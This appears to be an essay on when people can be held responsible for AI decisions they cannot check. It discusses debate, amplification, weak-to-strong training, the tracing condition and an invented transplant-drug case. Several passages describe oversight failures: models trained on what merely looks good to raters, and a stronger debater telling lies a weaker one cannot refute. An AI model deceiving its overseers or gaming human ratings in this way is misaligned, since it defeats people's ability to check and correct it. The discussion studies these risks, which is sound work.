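# Endorsing or Deferring: Two Grounds of Human Authorship over AI Decisions

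## What do people contribute to an AI decision they cannot check?

A person has authorship over an AI decision when the decision is her own, so that others can ask her to answer for it. Authorship is easy to identify when a person checks a system's proposal before acting on it. For example, a bank officer who reads a program's loan recommendation, corrects it and signs it has made the decision her own. Authorship is much harder to identify when the system decides better than the people who oversee it, because nobody can then check its proposal in full.

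Researchers have proposed two ways for people to supervise AI systems whose decisions they cannot check. People can judge arguments for and against what a system proposes, or they can answer questions within their competence and rely on a model to extend those answers to questions beyond it. A person has some part in the decision under both methods, but her contribution and her position when asked to defend the result differ considerably between them.

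### How models learn from people

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. People train a model on labels by supplying examples with the right answer (the label) attached, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the model's answers come close to the labels. For a drug-dosing model, an example might be a patient's age, kidney function and latest blood test, labelled with the dose an experienced clinician would give. Language models first go through pretraining, a far larger stage in which they learn to predict the text in an enormous collection. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to direct its existing abilities towards a particular task.

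Generalisation is the step from the labelled cases to new ones, and the labels never determine it completely. Suppose clinicians lowered the dose for every patient over sixty in the examples, and these were also the only patients with failing kidneys. "Lower the dose for older patients" and "lower the dose for failing kidneys" then fit the labels equally well, but they give different doses for a thirty-year-old with failing kidneys. Two rules can match on every training example and still differ on every other case. Inductive bias is whatever leads a model to one generalisation rather than another that fits the same training data. It depends on the model's design, the training procedure and what the model learned in pretraining, none of which the clinicians who wrote the labels chose.

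Labels can also be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, point out that a capable model might then learn to imitate its supervisor, errors included, because it is trained to match the supervisor's labels. They hope it will do better. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some representation of whether code follows instructions, so the labels need only draw out that representation.

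Many tasks have no single right answer to train a model on, so developers use human preferences instead. People rate or compare the model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Burns and colleagues consider it very effective, provided that the raters can tell good behaviour from bad.

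### When the supervisor knows less

That condition is easy to overlook because it has mostly held. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Ansh observes that modern machine learning relies heavily on labellers who are more capable than the model that learns from them, and expects the trouble to grow as models improve. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Training would still reward whatever people rated highly, just as before, but that might be only what looked good to them.

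Oversight can fail because reviewers lack the time to check a decision or because they lack the competence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who face too many intermediate actions and outputs to review meaningfully. More reviewers or slower systems would help with that, but not with a decision that exceeds the competence of every available reviewer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses a remark about this second problem by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who say that relying on humans to monitor systems whose whole purpose is to improve on human performance is close to a contradiction.

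In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* remarks that no human can digest that much. Alpöge had chosen the approach, and Claude supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he admitted he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. A day after the release, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted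 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team compressed the code to about 76,000 lines, so "cannot check" was true at the end of 2026 but may not stay true for long.

The medical evidence is more mixed. In *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems*, Parsons, a physician, cites an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1, by then no longer the company's newest model, outperformed experienced doctors at diagnosing real emergency-room patients. Parsons thinks doctors are still better at deciding what to do once they have the diagnosis. Medicine also has no program comparable to Lean that can certify a treatment nobody can explain.

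### Two responses

Ansh sorts the proposed remedies by what they try to improve. Scalable oversight methods strengthen human overseers by helping them supervise work they cannot check unaided. These methods include debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into parts for AI assistants to answer. Weak-to-strong training tries to make a strong model generalise well from a weak overseer's imperfect labels, without strengthening the overseer.

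Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training remain largely research proposals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that debate might not scale to superhuman systems. Burns and colleagues offered their weak-to-strong training methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits on the strong model to the weak model that teaches it and to the training objective.

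Ansh would like researchers to treat the two as a single research direction and mix them freely. This is sensible advice for someone who wants accurate answers, since it hardly matters whether the accuracy comes from a better overseer or a lucky inductive bias. But someone who will have to answer for the decision needs to know what she herself did, and she cannot learn that from a test-set score.

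### Endorsement and deference

Endorsement is accepting something after weighing reasons for and against it. Deference is accepting an output because of its source, without weighing the reasons for that output.

A surgeon recommends removing a patient's gall bladder. The patient asks why and learns that the stones will probably cause further attacks and that the operation carries a small risk of injury to the bile duct. She asks what would happen if she waited, then agrees because she finds the case for operating stronger. She has endorsed the recommendation, for reasons that concern the operation itself. Another patient gets the same advice and signs the form because the surgeon has done the operation for twenty years. He has deferred. He may have chosen his surgeon with great care, but his reasons for agreeing concern the surgeon rather than the operation.

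Neither patient devised the treatment, but authorship does not require that. A head teacher who signs a letter her deputy drafted has made it her own, and she must face the parents who object to it. Authorship in this sense therefore differs from credit. The argument over the Riemann proof has mostly been about credit. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* describes a prize committee that cannot yet decide whether Alpöge should receive the million-dollar prize. The number theorist Frank Calegari defended him by invoking a library that holds every possible book. He argued that Alpöge had found the right volume and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense. That may well settle what he deserves, but if the volume were a dosing manual and he had handed it to a hospital, people would still expect him to explain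 why he chose it.

The patient who deferred may be an author of her operation, just like the patient who endorsed hers, because people are responsible for whom they trust. A father who leaves his child with a stranger cannot excuse himself by saying that he left every later decision to the stranger.

### Output, argument, mechanism

A person can endorse an AI system's output, an argument for that output, or the mechanism, meaning the process that produces the outputs. A pharmacist who recalculates a proposed dose and finds it right endorses an output, and she can do so without hearing an argument for it. A doctor who accepts the dose because she has heard the case for it and finds it stronger than the case against endorses an argument. A hospital committee may instead study how engineers built and tested the dosing program and on which patients it tends to fail. If the committee then approves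 the program, it endorses a mechanism, and it may do so without looking at any individual dose.

A convincing argument can lead to a bad output. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Terence Tao complains that bad mathematics could once be recognized by its bad writing, but that AI has broken this signal because its answers "will always look convincing", whether right or wrong. This is a serious problem for debate, where, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the human judge assesses the arguments rather than the underlying task.

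A person can also defer on one thing while endorsing another. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said in the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that he did not yet understand the Riemann proof, but that the computer is far pickier than he is, so a proof that passes its check will very probably satisfy him. He accepts the theorem in deference to the checker, without having weighed the argument himself. But he endorses the checker, because its pickiness gives him a reason to trust it. There are other reasons to trust it. For instance, programmers have written the core of Lean several times in different languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another.

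Kontorovich endorses only the last part of the mechanism, the filter that a finished proof must pass. Claude's search for the proof remains opaque, but this does little harm for a theorem because the filter rejects any step that does not follow. A dosing rule passes through no such filter, so anyone who endorses the mechanism behind it has to say something about the model itself, and much depends on whether anyone can. The tracing condition, in its original form, concerns the mechanism. It requires that a system's actions lead back to a person who understands the system and knows that others may hold her to account.

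### A case: the transplant drug

The hospital in this case is invented, but the drug is real. Tacrolimus keeps the immune system from attacking a transplanted organ, and it is hard to dose. *Machine learning driven precision medicine in tacrolimus dosing* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow range of useful concentrations and wide variation between patients. Too little of the drug is associated with organ rejection, and too much often causes severe toxicity. Researchers already apply machine learning to dosing. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* lists nine studies, including a randomised trial of 62 patients in which a dosing algorithm kept them closer to the target range and shortened hospital stays by a third.

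In the invented hospital, an AI system analyses the records of many thousands of transplant patients and proposes a new dosing rule. The rule gives some patients less tacrolimus than the current protocol does, because of interactions among dozens of variables. No clinician can check the analysis in full.

A trial would help, but it could easily miss a rare harm. If the trial applied the new rule to half of its 62 patients, there would be a nearly three in four chance that none of them suffered a harm that affects one patient in a hundred.

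In version A, two AI systems argue before a doctor from the transplant unit, one for the rule and one against it. The doctor questions them on the points she can follow, weighs each side's account of the rest, and decides in favour of the rule. The hospital adopts it.

In version B, clinicians first labelled a few thousand easier dosing cases where they felt sure of the right dose. Engineers fine-tuned a strong model on those labels, and the model produced the rule for the harder cases. The medical director knows that the model did well on the easier cases, and she adopts its rule without anyone hearing an argument for it.

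The rule and its consequences are identical in both versions. Within a year, several patients from one small group lose their new organs because the rule gave them too little of the drug. Their families want to know whose decision this was.

The doctor in version A can repeat the argument that persuaded her, but she never saw most of the analysis behind it, and AI systems selected what she heard. The clinicians in version B can defend every label they wrote, but none of those labels concerned a patient like these. The director can explain why she relied on the model, but if the families ask why the rule lowered this dose, she can only tell them where the rule came from. The engineers know how the training went but have no view about tacrolimus. Perhaps one of these people authored the decision, or several did in part. Or perhaps nobody did, and the families face what philosophers call a responsibility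 gap, where someone should answer for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

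## What does the tracing condition ask of a human being?

The families in the transplant case want to know whose decision the dosing rule was. Philosophers have often approached such questions by asking what excuses a person. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini 2009) starts from two excuses that most theorists of responsibility accept. "I couldn't help it" excuses a kleptomaniac whose desire to steal is irresistible. "I didn't know, and nobody could have expected me to" excuses a man who mentions a friend's party to that friend because no one told him it was a surprise. Each excuse corresponds to a condition on responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person is responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it (the control condition) and knew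 enough about it and its consequences (the epistemic condition).

The tracing condition grew out of a theory of control, although most of what it requires of a person is knowledge.

### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published that theory in 1998, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted it to machines in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Fischer and Ravizza use the term "guidance control" for the control that responsibility requires. A person has it when the mechanism behind her action is her own and responds moderately well to reasons. The mechanism may be careful deliberation or simple habit.

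A mechanism responds to reasons if it lets the person recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and act on them, in a broad enough range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who could rescue someone in the street at no serious risk. He agrees that he ought to help, but his phobia makes it extremely hard to go outside. Drugs, brain lesions and addiction can excuse people in the same way. But the standard is fairly low. Fischer and Tognazzini explain that the mechanism must recognise reasons regularly but only has to react to them weakly. Someone who sees why she should stop but carries on is therefore still responsible.

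Under the ownership condition, a mechanism is a person's own once she has taken responsibility for it. To do that, she must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may have moral reactions to her because of those effects. She must also base both views on appropriate evidence.

A person can take ownership of a mechanism she did not make, even one outside her head. Suppose she settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She has no reason to prefer heads or tails, cannot control how the coin lands, and could never explain why it came up heads. But she knew the coin was random and chose to rely on it. She thereby took responsibility for the process, so others may hold her to account for the result.

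Manipulation can defeat ownership. After brainwashing, subliminal persuasion or very strong nudging, a person may still respond to reasons quite well, but she has good grounds not to regard the process that moves her as her own.

### From minds to machines

Fischer and Ravizza mainly considered processes within a single person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from philosophers who hold that a person's thinking can extend into the tools she uses. An autonomous weapon or a dosing program then counts as part of the mechanism through which people act. They turn the two halves of guidance control into two conditions that a system must satisfy to be under meaningful human control.

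Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have classed a husky in the snow as a wolf. Unlike tracking, which concerns the system's behaviour, tracing concerns what some person understands. A dosing program could satisfy tracking by weighing exactly the considerations that clinicians care about, but still fail tracing because nobody understood it. Better AI systems might therefore improve tracking while making tracing harder to satisfy.

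Ownership becomes the tracing condition, named after an idea that moral philosophers already used for cases such as drunk driving. A driver too drunk to control his car causes a serious accident. He could not help it at that moment, but earlier in the evening he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive home and might hurt someone. His responsibility for the accident traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea instead, responsibility would not trace back to him.

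In the drunk driver's case, the trace connects two moments in one man's life. With an AI system, it may have to run through several people and through a machine that does some of the deciding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who satisfies two clauses:

(a) she understands, or could come to understand, what the system is capable of and what its use may bring about;

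The tracing condition also requires that a person understand, or be able to understand, that others may rightly praise or blame her for how the system affects the world, given her role.

Both clauses concern the system and a person's relation to it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that every action of the system must be traceable to someone's understanding of the system, but nobody has to approve each action. They likewise describe ownership as understanding and endorsing the mechanism that leads to one's action. So a hospital committee that endorses a dosing program as a mechanism could satisfy this requirement through one of its members.

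The clauses mention only understanding, and the words "could come to" weaken even that requirement. A director who never opened the test results might satisfy clause (a) because she could have read them. This is sensible for assigning blame, since people could otherwise escape responsibility by staying ignorant. But it describes endorsement poorly, because the director has weighed no reasons for or against the program. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to want more than their clauses state. Immediately afterwards, they say that a system is under meaningful human control only if its actions lead back to "understanding and endorsing by some human person".

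They also want tracing to help before anything goes wrong. A person who understands the system and expects to answer for it has both the ability and a motive to prevent harm, which is more useful to patients than identifying who was responsible afterwards.

### The pilot and the commander

Modern airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that can make an aircraft swerve away from another and coordinate the manoeuvre with it. In a split-second emergency, the standard policy is for the pilot to defer to the system. He can override it, and airlines have rules for when he should, such as when the other pilot is obviously overriding his own system. But he has no time to work out whether a particular manoeuvre is right.

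A pilot who defers to a system's output in the air can still be responsible for the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw here on van den Hoven's earlier argument that, before the pilot enters his working environment, he should check whether it will let him do what he ought to do, or have others inspect it for him. If he could have checked but did not, and is then locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the check he skipped. Endorsing the mechanism on the ground, where he has the chance to do so, makes it defensible for him to defer to its output in the air.

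The pilot's check also depends on deference. He has not tested the sensors or read the software himself, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics who have. If one of them failed and the pilot could not have known, responsibility may trace back to that person instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers also have a duty to build the system so that its users can find out what they need to know without undue difficulty. If a hospital bought a dosing program and its makers refused to release the error rates, the hospital would have grounds for complaint even before the program made an error.

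The tracing condition can fail when the people who understand the system are not the people who expect to answer for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know their weapon's limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that military commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that strategic decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon, for lack of training or experience. Together the two groups meet both clauses, but no individual does, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven regard the result as a responsibility gap.

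An institution cannot close such a gap just by naming someone responsible. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car with a test driver on board killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the crash and says that arbitrarily designating the driver or a software engineer as responsible would not satisfy the tracing condition. The responsible person needs suitable training and a system that lets her act on her responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, say that designers should give a person responsibility in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system.

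A person can satisfy the tracing condition and still be guilty of wrongdoing. A commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, is culpable because she has the weapon under meaningful human control.

### Four tests

A person who is to have authorship over an AI decision through tracing should pass four tests.

- Understanding: she understands what the system can do and what its use may bring about.
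- Awareness: she knows that she will have to answer for those effects.
- Unity: she passes both of these tests herself, without a colleague supplying half.
- Independence: nobody manipulated the judgement by which she came to rely on the system.

The tests of understanding and awareness come from clauses (a) and (b), and the test of unity comes from the case of the programmers and commanders. The test of independence comes from Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition. The 2018 definition has no clause for it, but the test is still needed. Suppose a company secretly conditions a hospital director to feel confident whenever she sees its product. She might know the product's error rates and fully expect to answer for adopting it, but her decision would be partly the company's work, much as the accident of the man with the drugged tea was partly someone else's.

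Large organisations will find the test of unity hardest. No single person at an aircraft manufacturer knows everything about an airliner, and the same is probably true of any large AI system. The pilot's case suggests how someone could pass anyway. She may rely on competent inspectors for much of what she knows, as long as she ends up knowing what the system does, where it is unreliable and what is likely to happen when it fails, and not only that a competent inspector exists.

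### What counts as understanding?

What the tracing condition asks of a person depends largely on how demanding the word "understand" is. Kozlovski asks whether knowing how a system typically behaves is enough, or whether a person needs expert knowledge of its inner logic. He says the framework is deliberately vague on this point so that designers can adapt it to different settings. Later in the paper, he connects understanding with access to the reasons behind a system's recommendations. It helps to distinguish two readings, because a person may satisfy one but not the other.

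On the behaviour reading, a person understands a system if she knows what it does in different circumstances, how often it fails, and for whom. The director of a transplant unit would understand a dosing program in this sense if she knew that it kept most patients within the target range and did worse with patients who had received a second transplant. On the reasons reading, she must also have access to the grounds for its outputs. If the program lowered a patient's dose, she would need to be able to find out which facts about him led to that dose and why they supported it.

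Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never choose between these readings, but their military example favours the one about behaviour. They borrow a list from Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. It covers the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that battlespace, and how much supervision the mission may need. The general should also ask whether her staff could switch the weapon off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Every item concerns what the weapon will do or what people can do about it, so a general could work through the list without learning why the weapon selects one target over another.

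The coin toss also favours the behaviour reading, since the person who tossed the coin must answer for the outcome even though there is no reason why it came up heads. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask for slightly more. They restate the tracing condition as one of "proper moral and technical understanding", and compare the system to a thermometer. On their account, someone who didn't know that mercury expands and contracts would lack that understanding, presumably even if she could read the scale. But that is general knowledge of how thermometers work, which is much less than an explanation of each reading.

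Those who favour the reasons reading usually have decision-support systems in mind. In a case by Baum and colleagues, for example, a recruiter cannot see why a hiring program rejects an applicant. Kozlovski considers explanations the most straightforward way to deal with responsibility gaps in such systems, and a common one, but he warns against reducing tracing to explainability. Santoni De Sio (2024) goes further in a passage that Kozlovski quotes from *Human Freedom in the Age of AI*, calling explainability an interesting element in a complex strategy, but neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps.

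The 2018 cases support him. Explanations are not sufficient, because the programmers could have had a perfect explanation of every shot their weapon fired and still have thought someone else should answer for it. The coin toss suggests that explanations are not necessary either, because a person can take responsibility for a process that has no reasons behind its results.

A coin, however, is unusually easy to understand. It behaves the same way whatever question it settles, and everyone knows its error rate in advance. A learned model may do well on every patient in the tests but badly on a group the tests left out. If old age and failing kidneys always went together in those tests, a director who knew only the results could not tell which of the two had lowered the doses. An accurate explanation of a single dose might show her, and so tell her which untested patients to worry about. The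 behaviour reading is therefore adequate where testing has covered the cases the system will handle. Elsewhere, access to reasons may be the only way to learn how the system will behave, in which case even the behaviour reading requires it.

### How much must she foresee?

Clause (a) also covers the effects of using the system, where tracing faces an objection that philosophers raised long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argues that when we trace someone's responsibility back to an earlier moment, the person often could not have known then what would follow.

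In Vargas's best-known case, a middle manager called Jeff tells a group of long-serving employees, rudely and insensitively, that they are losing their jobs. Jeff is a jerk and never reflects on it. Even if his character is now so settled that he cannot behave otherwise, most people would still hold him responsible. His responsibility would then have to come from something earlier. At fifteen, Jeff noticed that jerks seemed to do better with girls and freely decided to become one, but no fifteen-year-old could foresee that this would lead him to humiliate these employees decades later. Vargas concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, revise their account of what knowledge responsibility requires, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

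Anyone who approves a learning system is in a position rather like the young Jeff's. She helps fix a disposition that later produces particular actions in circumstances she never pictured. If Vargas is right, tracing will tend to fail for the systems where people most need it.

Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Vargas asks for too much detail. They doubt that Jeff lacks control, since habitual behaviour can still respond to reasons, but they grant the point for the sake of argument. What Jeff did can be described as firing those employees on that day in that manner, as firing some employees badly at some company, or, more generally still, as treating some people badly because of his character. As a boy, Jeff could not have foreseen the firing, but he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, and Fischer and Tognazzini think this is enough. We already hold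 drunk drivers responsible in this way, although they did not know when they got drunk whom they would hit or on which street.

Two of their other replies apply even more directly to AI. Ruben comes home from a football match after a few beers, throws his four-year-old niece in the air as he always does, and drops her. He could not have foreseen that he would drop her this time, but he could have foreseen that he might, and responsibility requires no more than that. Paulina takes her small son to a park in Florida without learning about the wildlife, and freezes in fear when an alligator appears. Fischer and Tognazzini are inclined to excuse her. If she is responsible, they say, it is because she should have found out about the dangers beforehand. Ignorance does not excuse someone who should have found out, which fits the wording of clause (a), where what she could have come to understand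 counts as well as what she did understand.

Shabo (2014) points out in *More Trouble with Tracing* that the reply depends on describing what people later did in the right way. A very broad description makes everything foreseeable. The medical director surely foresaw that the dosing model might harm some patient at some point, because every drug and every doctor might. If that were enough, the foresight requirement would exclude nobody. But if she had to foresee that a particular group would lose their organs within a year, hardly anyone could meet it.

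A workable description of the foreseen harm is one specific enough to have given her a reason to act differently. "The model may underdose patients unlike those it was tested on" meets that standard, because it would have been a reason to find out which patients those were, to monitor their blood levels more closely, or to keep them on the old protocol. If nobody could have identified even that much before the rule came into use, the understanding test fails for good reason. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, likewise holds that closer attention to the epistemic condition makes tracing much less problematic.

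Some philosophers would drop tracing. Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* reports that Matt King argues that recklessness or negligence can fully explain the responsibility of people like the drunk driver, and that Andrew Khoury denies that anyone can be responsible for the consequences of an action. On King's view, the medical director's fault, if she has one, is that she took a careless risk when she adopted the rule. Under either King's view or tracing, an investigator would have to look at her decision to adopt the rule and what she knew at the time. The difference for the families is that tracing would make her responsible for the loss itself, as well as for taking a careless risk with their relatives' organs.

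### Three senses of responsibility

So far, "responsible" has had several meanings. Kozlovski separates them with the case of Herbert, an executive who has the final say over his company's hiring. Herbert interviews the candidates, hires Abigail and turns down April, who complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity. A panel investigates and finds him responsible for discrimination.

The panel may mean that Herbert is accountable. He knew enough, had enough control and has no excuse, so blame or sanctions are appropriate. It may instead mean that he is answerable. As the person who ranked the candidates and made the decision, he can explain and justify it. Or it may mean that the rejection is attributable to him, in that it expresses his values and shows what kind of man he is.

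These senses do not always apply together. The woman who tossed a coin is accountable for the outcome but only partly answerable for it. She can explain why she left the matter to chance, but not why it turned out as it did. We may learn something about her values from her choice to toss the coin (perhaps she thought the options equally good, or did not much care), but not from the side it landed on.

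Clause (b) concerns other people's moral reactions, so the tracing condition as written mainly secures accountability. A director who understands a dosing program only by its behaviour can be accountable for the harm it does, and she can answer for her decision to use it. To answer for a particular dose, she would need to know the grounds for it, which takes the kind of access that the reasons reading requires. The families in the transplant case may well want both answers. Whether a person can make herself answerable simply by taking responsibility is a separate question.

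### Whom do people blame?

If ordinary people ignored the tracing condition when they assigned blame, a rule based on it might strike them as arbitrary. *In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, describes two online experiments on whether they do, with 780 participants in all. Participants read about a hospital whose AI triage system misclassified a patient, leading to a preventable death. They judged the moral responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

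One experiment with 260 participants varied only the kind of human oversight, and each participant saw one of three versions. A person had to authorise the system's decisions ("in the loop"), could intervene when necessary ("on the loop"), or gave up control once the system was running ("out of the loop"). Participants' ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board hardly differed between the "in" and "on" versions, even though scholars and regulators place considerable weight on that distinction. Taking people out of the loop changed ratings of the nurse by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, and ratings of the IT staff and the board by more than 0.73. The AI system received about the same rating in all three versions.

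The other experiment, with 520 participants, combined those three kinds of oversight with hospitals that either satisfied or violated the tracking and tracing requirements. Violations increased the blame placed on the IT staff and the board but had no detectable effect on ratings of the nurse or the AI system. The reported increases are modest, although the researchers call them pronounced. After allowing for the other factors, violations explained about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board, which corresponds to differences of roughly 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations.

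Participants took the requirements into account only when judging those who had built or commissioned the system. The experiment varied tracking and tracing together, so we cannot tell how much of this was due to tracing. The result for the nurse is more troubling. By the reasoning in the pilot's case, an operator should bear less of the blame when the people upstream have left her with a system she could not properly have checked, but participants did not blame the nurse any less.

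An override may make matters worse for her. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found that people blame a human more for an AI system's mistake if she merely had the option of taking control. The pilot has that option, and so does any doctor who may depart from a recommended dose, however little either could have known about when to use it.

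Popular blame does not determine who is responsible. But a hospital that wants the right person to answer for its dosing rule has to decide who that is before the rule is used, because after a death people are likely to first blame whoever was nearest the patient.

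## What does a human judge endorse in debate and amplification?

In version A of the transplant case, a doctor heard two AI systems argue about the dosing rule and decided in favour of it. She weighed reasons, so she endorsed something, but what she endorsed depends on how much of the argument for the rule she heard and why she accepted the rest.

### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by debate on questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Debate is a game for two AI debaters and a human judge.

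1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training adjusts both debaters so that they win more often.

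Suppose a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no argument left that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Neither mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers unless doing so would change the outcome. Alice also cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bob only has to beat the answer she gave.

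In *AI safety via debate*, a debater can win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent made several good ones. The method depends on this rule because it allows a short exchange to stand in for a very large argument. In competitive debate, by contrast, a speaker loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered.

### Why one line of argument might be enough

Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater does best by being honest, since the opponent will expose a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

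They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Suppose a computer program with limited time replaces the human judge. Alone, the program can answer only the questions it can solve in that time. If a powerful adviser suggests solutions, the program can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with a sudoku. If two powerful players argue against each other and never make a mistake, the program can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took.

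One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her two counts add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, Bob points again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. Alice loses, as she would with any other false total, and the judge has only had to add pairs of counts and check whether one number is prime.

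The mathematical result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no errors. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy. The only experiment they report results for used an image classifier as the judge, so it could not show how well people would judge.

### How amplification works

Amplification, unlike debate, has no opponent. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a process in which a person divides a hard question into smaller ones, passes these to copies of an AI model, and works out an answer from the replies. Training then teaches the model to give that answer directly. At first the model's replies are useless, and the person can answer only what she could have answered alone. Once the model has learned to answer those easy questions, she can use its help to answer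 slightly harder ones, which it then learns to answer as well.

Amplification builds up in steps, as Beth Barnes explains on the podcast AXRP (2021). One model learns to do small tasks as a person would, and another learns to imitate the person and the first model working together. If all goes well, the result approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of the person.

Christiano and colleagues imagine someone comparing two designs for a public transport system. She might ask how useful each design would be, what it would cost, and what could go wrong. She could then split the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. To combine the replies, she has to decide how to compare different benefits and which risks are acceptable. The model has to learn what a good answer is from how she combines them, because nobody gives it a definition.

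It is still uncertain whether people can divide important questions in this way. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, using a hand-written program in place of a person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, but they acknowledge that they didn't test people or messy questions. They also trained a second model to imitate how the program divided questions, so that this model could supply most of the training data.

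### One step in a thousand

A claim might rest on ten subclaims, each of those on ten more, and each of those on ten final steps that a person could check. The argument would then have 1,000 final steps, and it would establish the claim only if all of them were sound.

In a debate, Alice defends the claim and lists its ten subclaims. Bob challenges one, and Alice lists the ten claims that support it. Bob challenges one of those, and Alice lists ten final steps. Bob challenges one step, and the judge checks it. The step is sound, so Alice wins.

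The judge has endorsed that step, because she examined it and found it correct. She may also have endorsed the path to it, if she looked at each list of ten and asked whether it would establish the claim above it. But she accepted the other 999 steps without looking at any of them, because Bob let them pass. He let nine subclaims pass at the top level, which contain 900 final steps. He let nine more pass at the next level, which contain 90, and nine single steps at the bottom.

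She would learn almost nothing from checking one step if Bob had chosen it at random. If one of the 1,000 steps were flawed, a random choice would miss it 999 times out of 1,000. Her check is informative because Bob wanted to win, so he presumably attacked the weakest step he could find. If that step was sound, the rest probably are too.

This is a good reason to accept the claim, but it depends mostly on Bob. The judge has to believe that he would have found a weaker step if there had been one, and could have shown her what was wrong with it. *AI safety via debate* adds that the debaters must be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute. Irving and colleagues would arrange this by using the same model for both.

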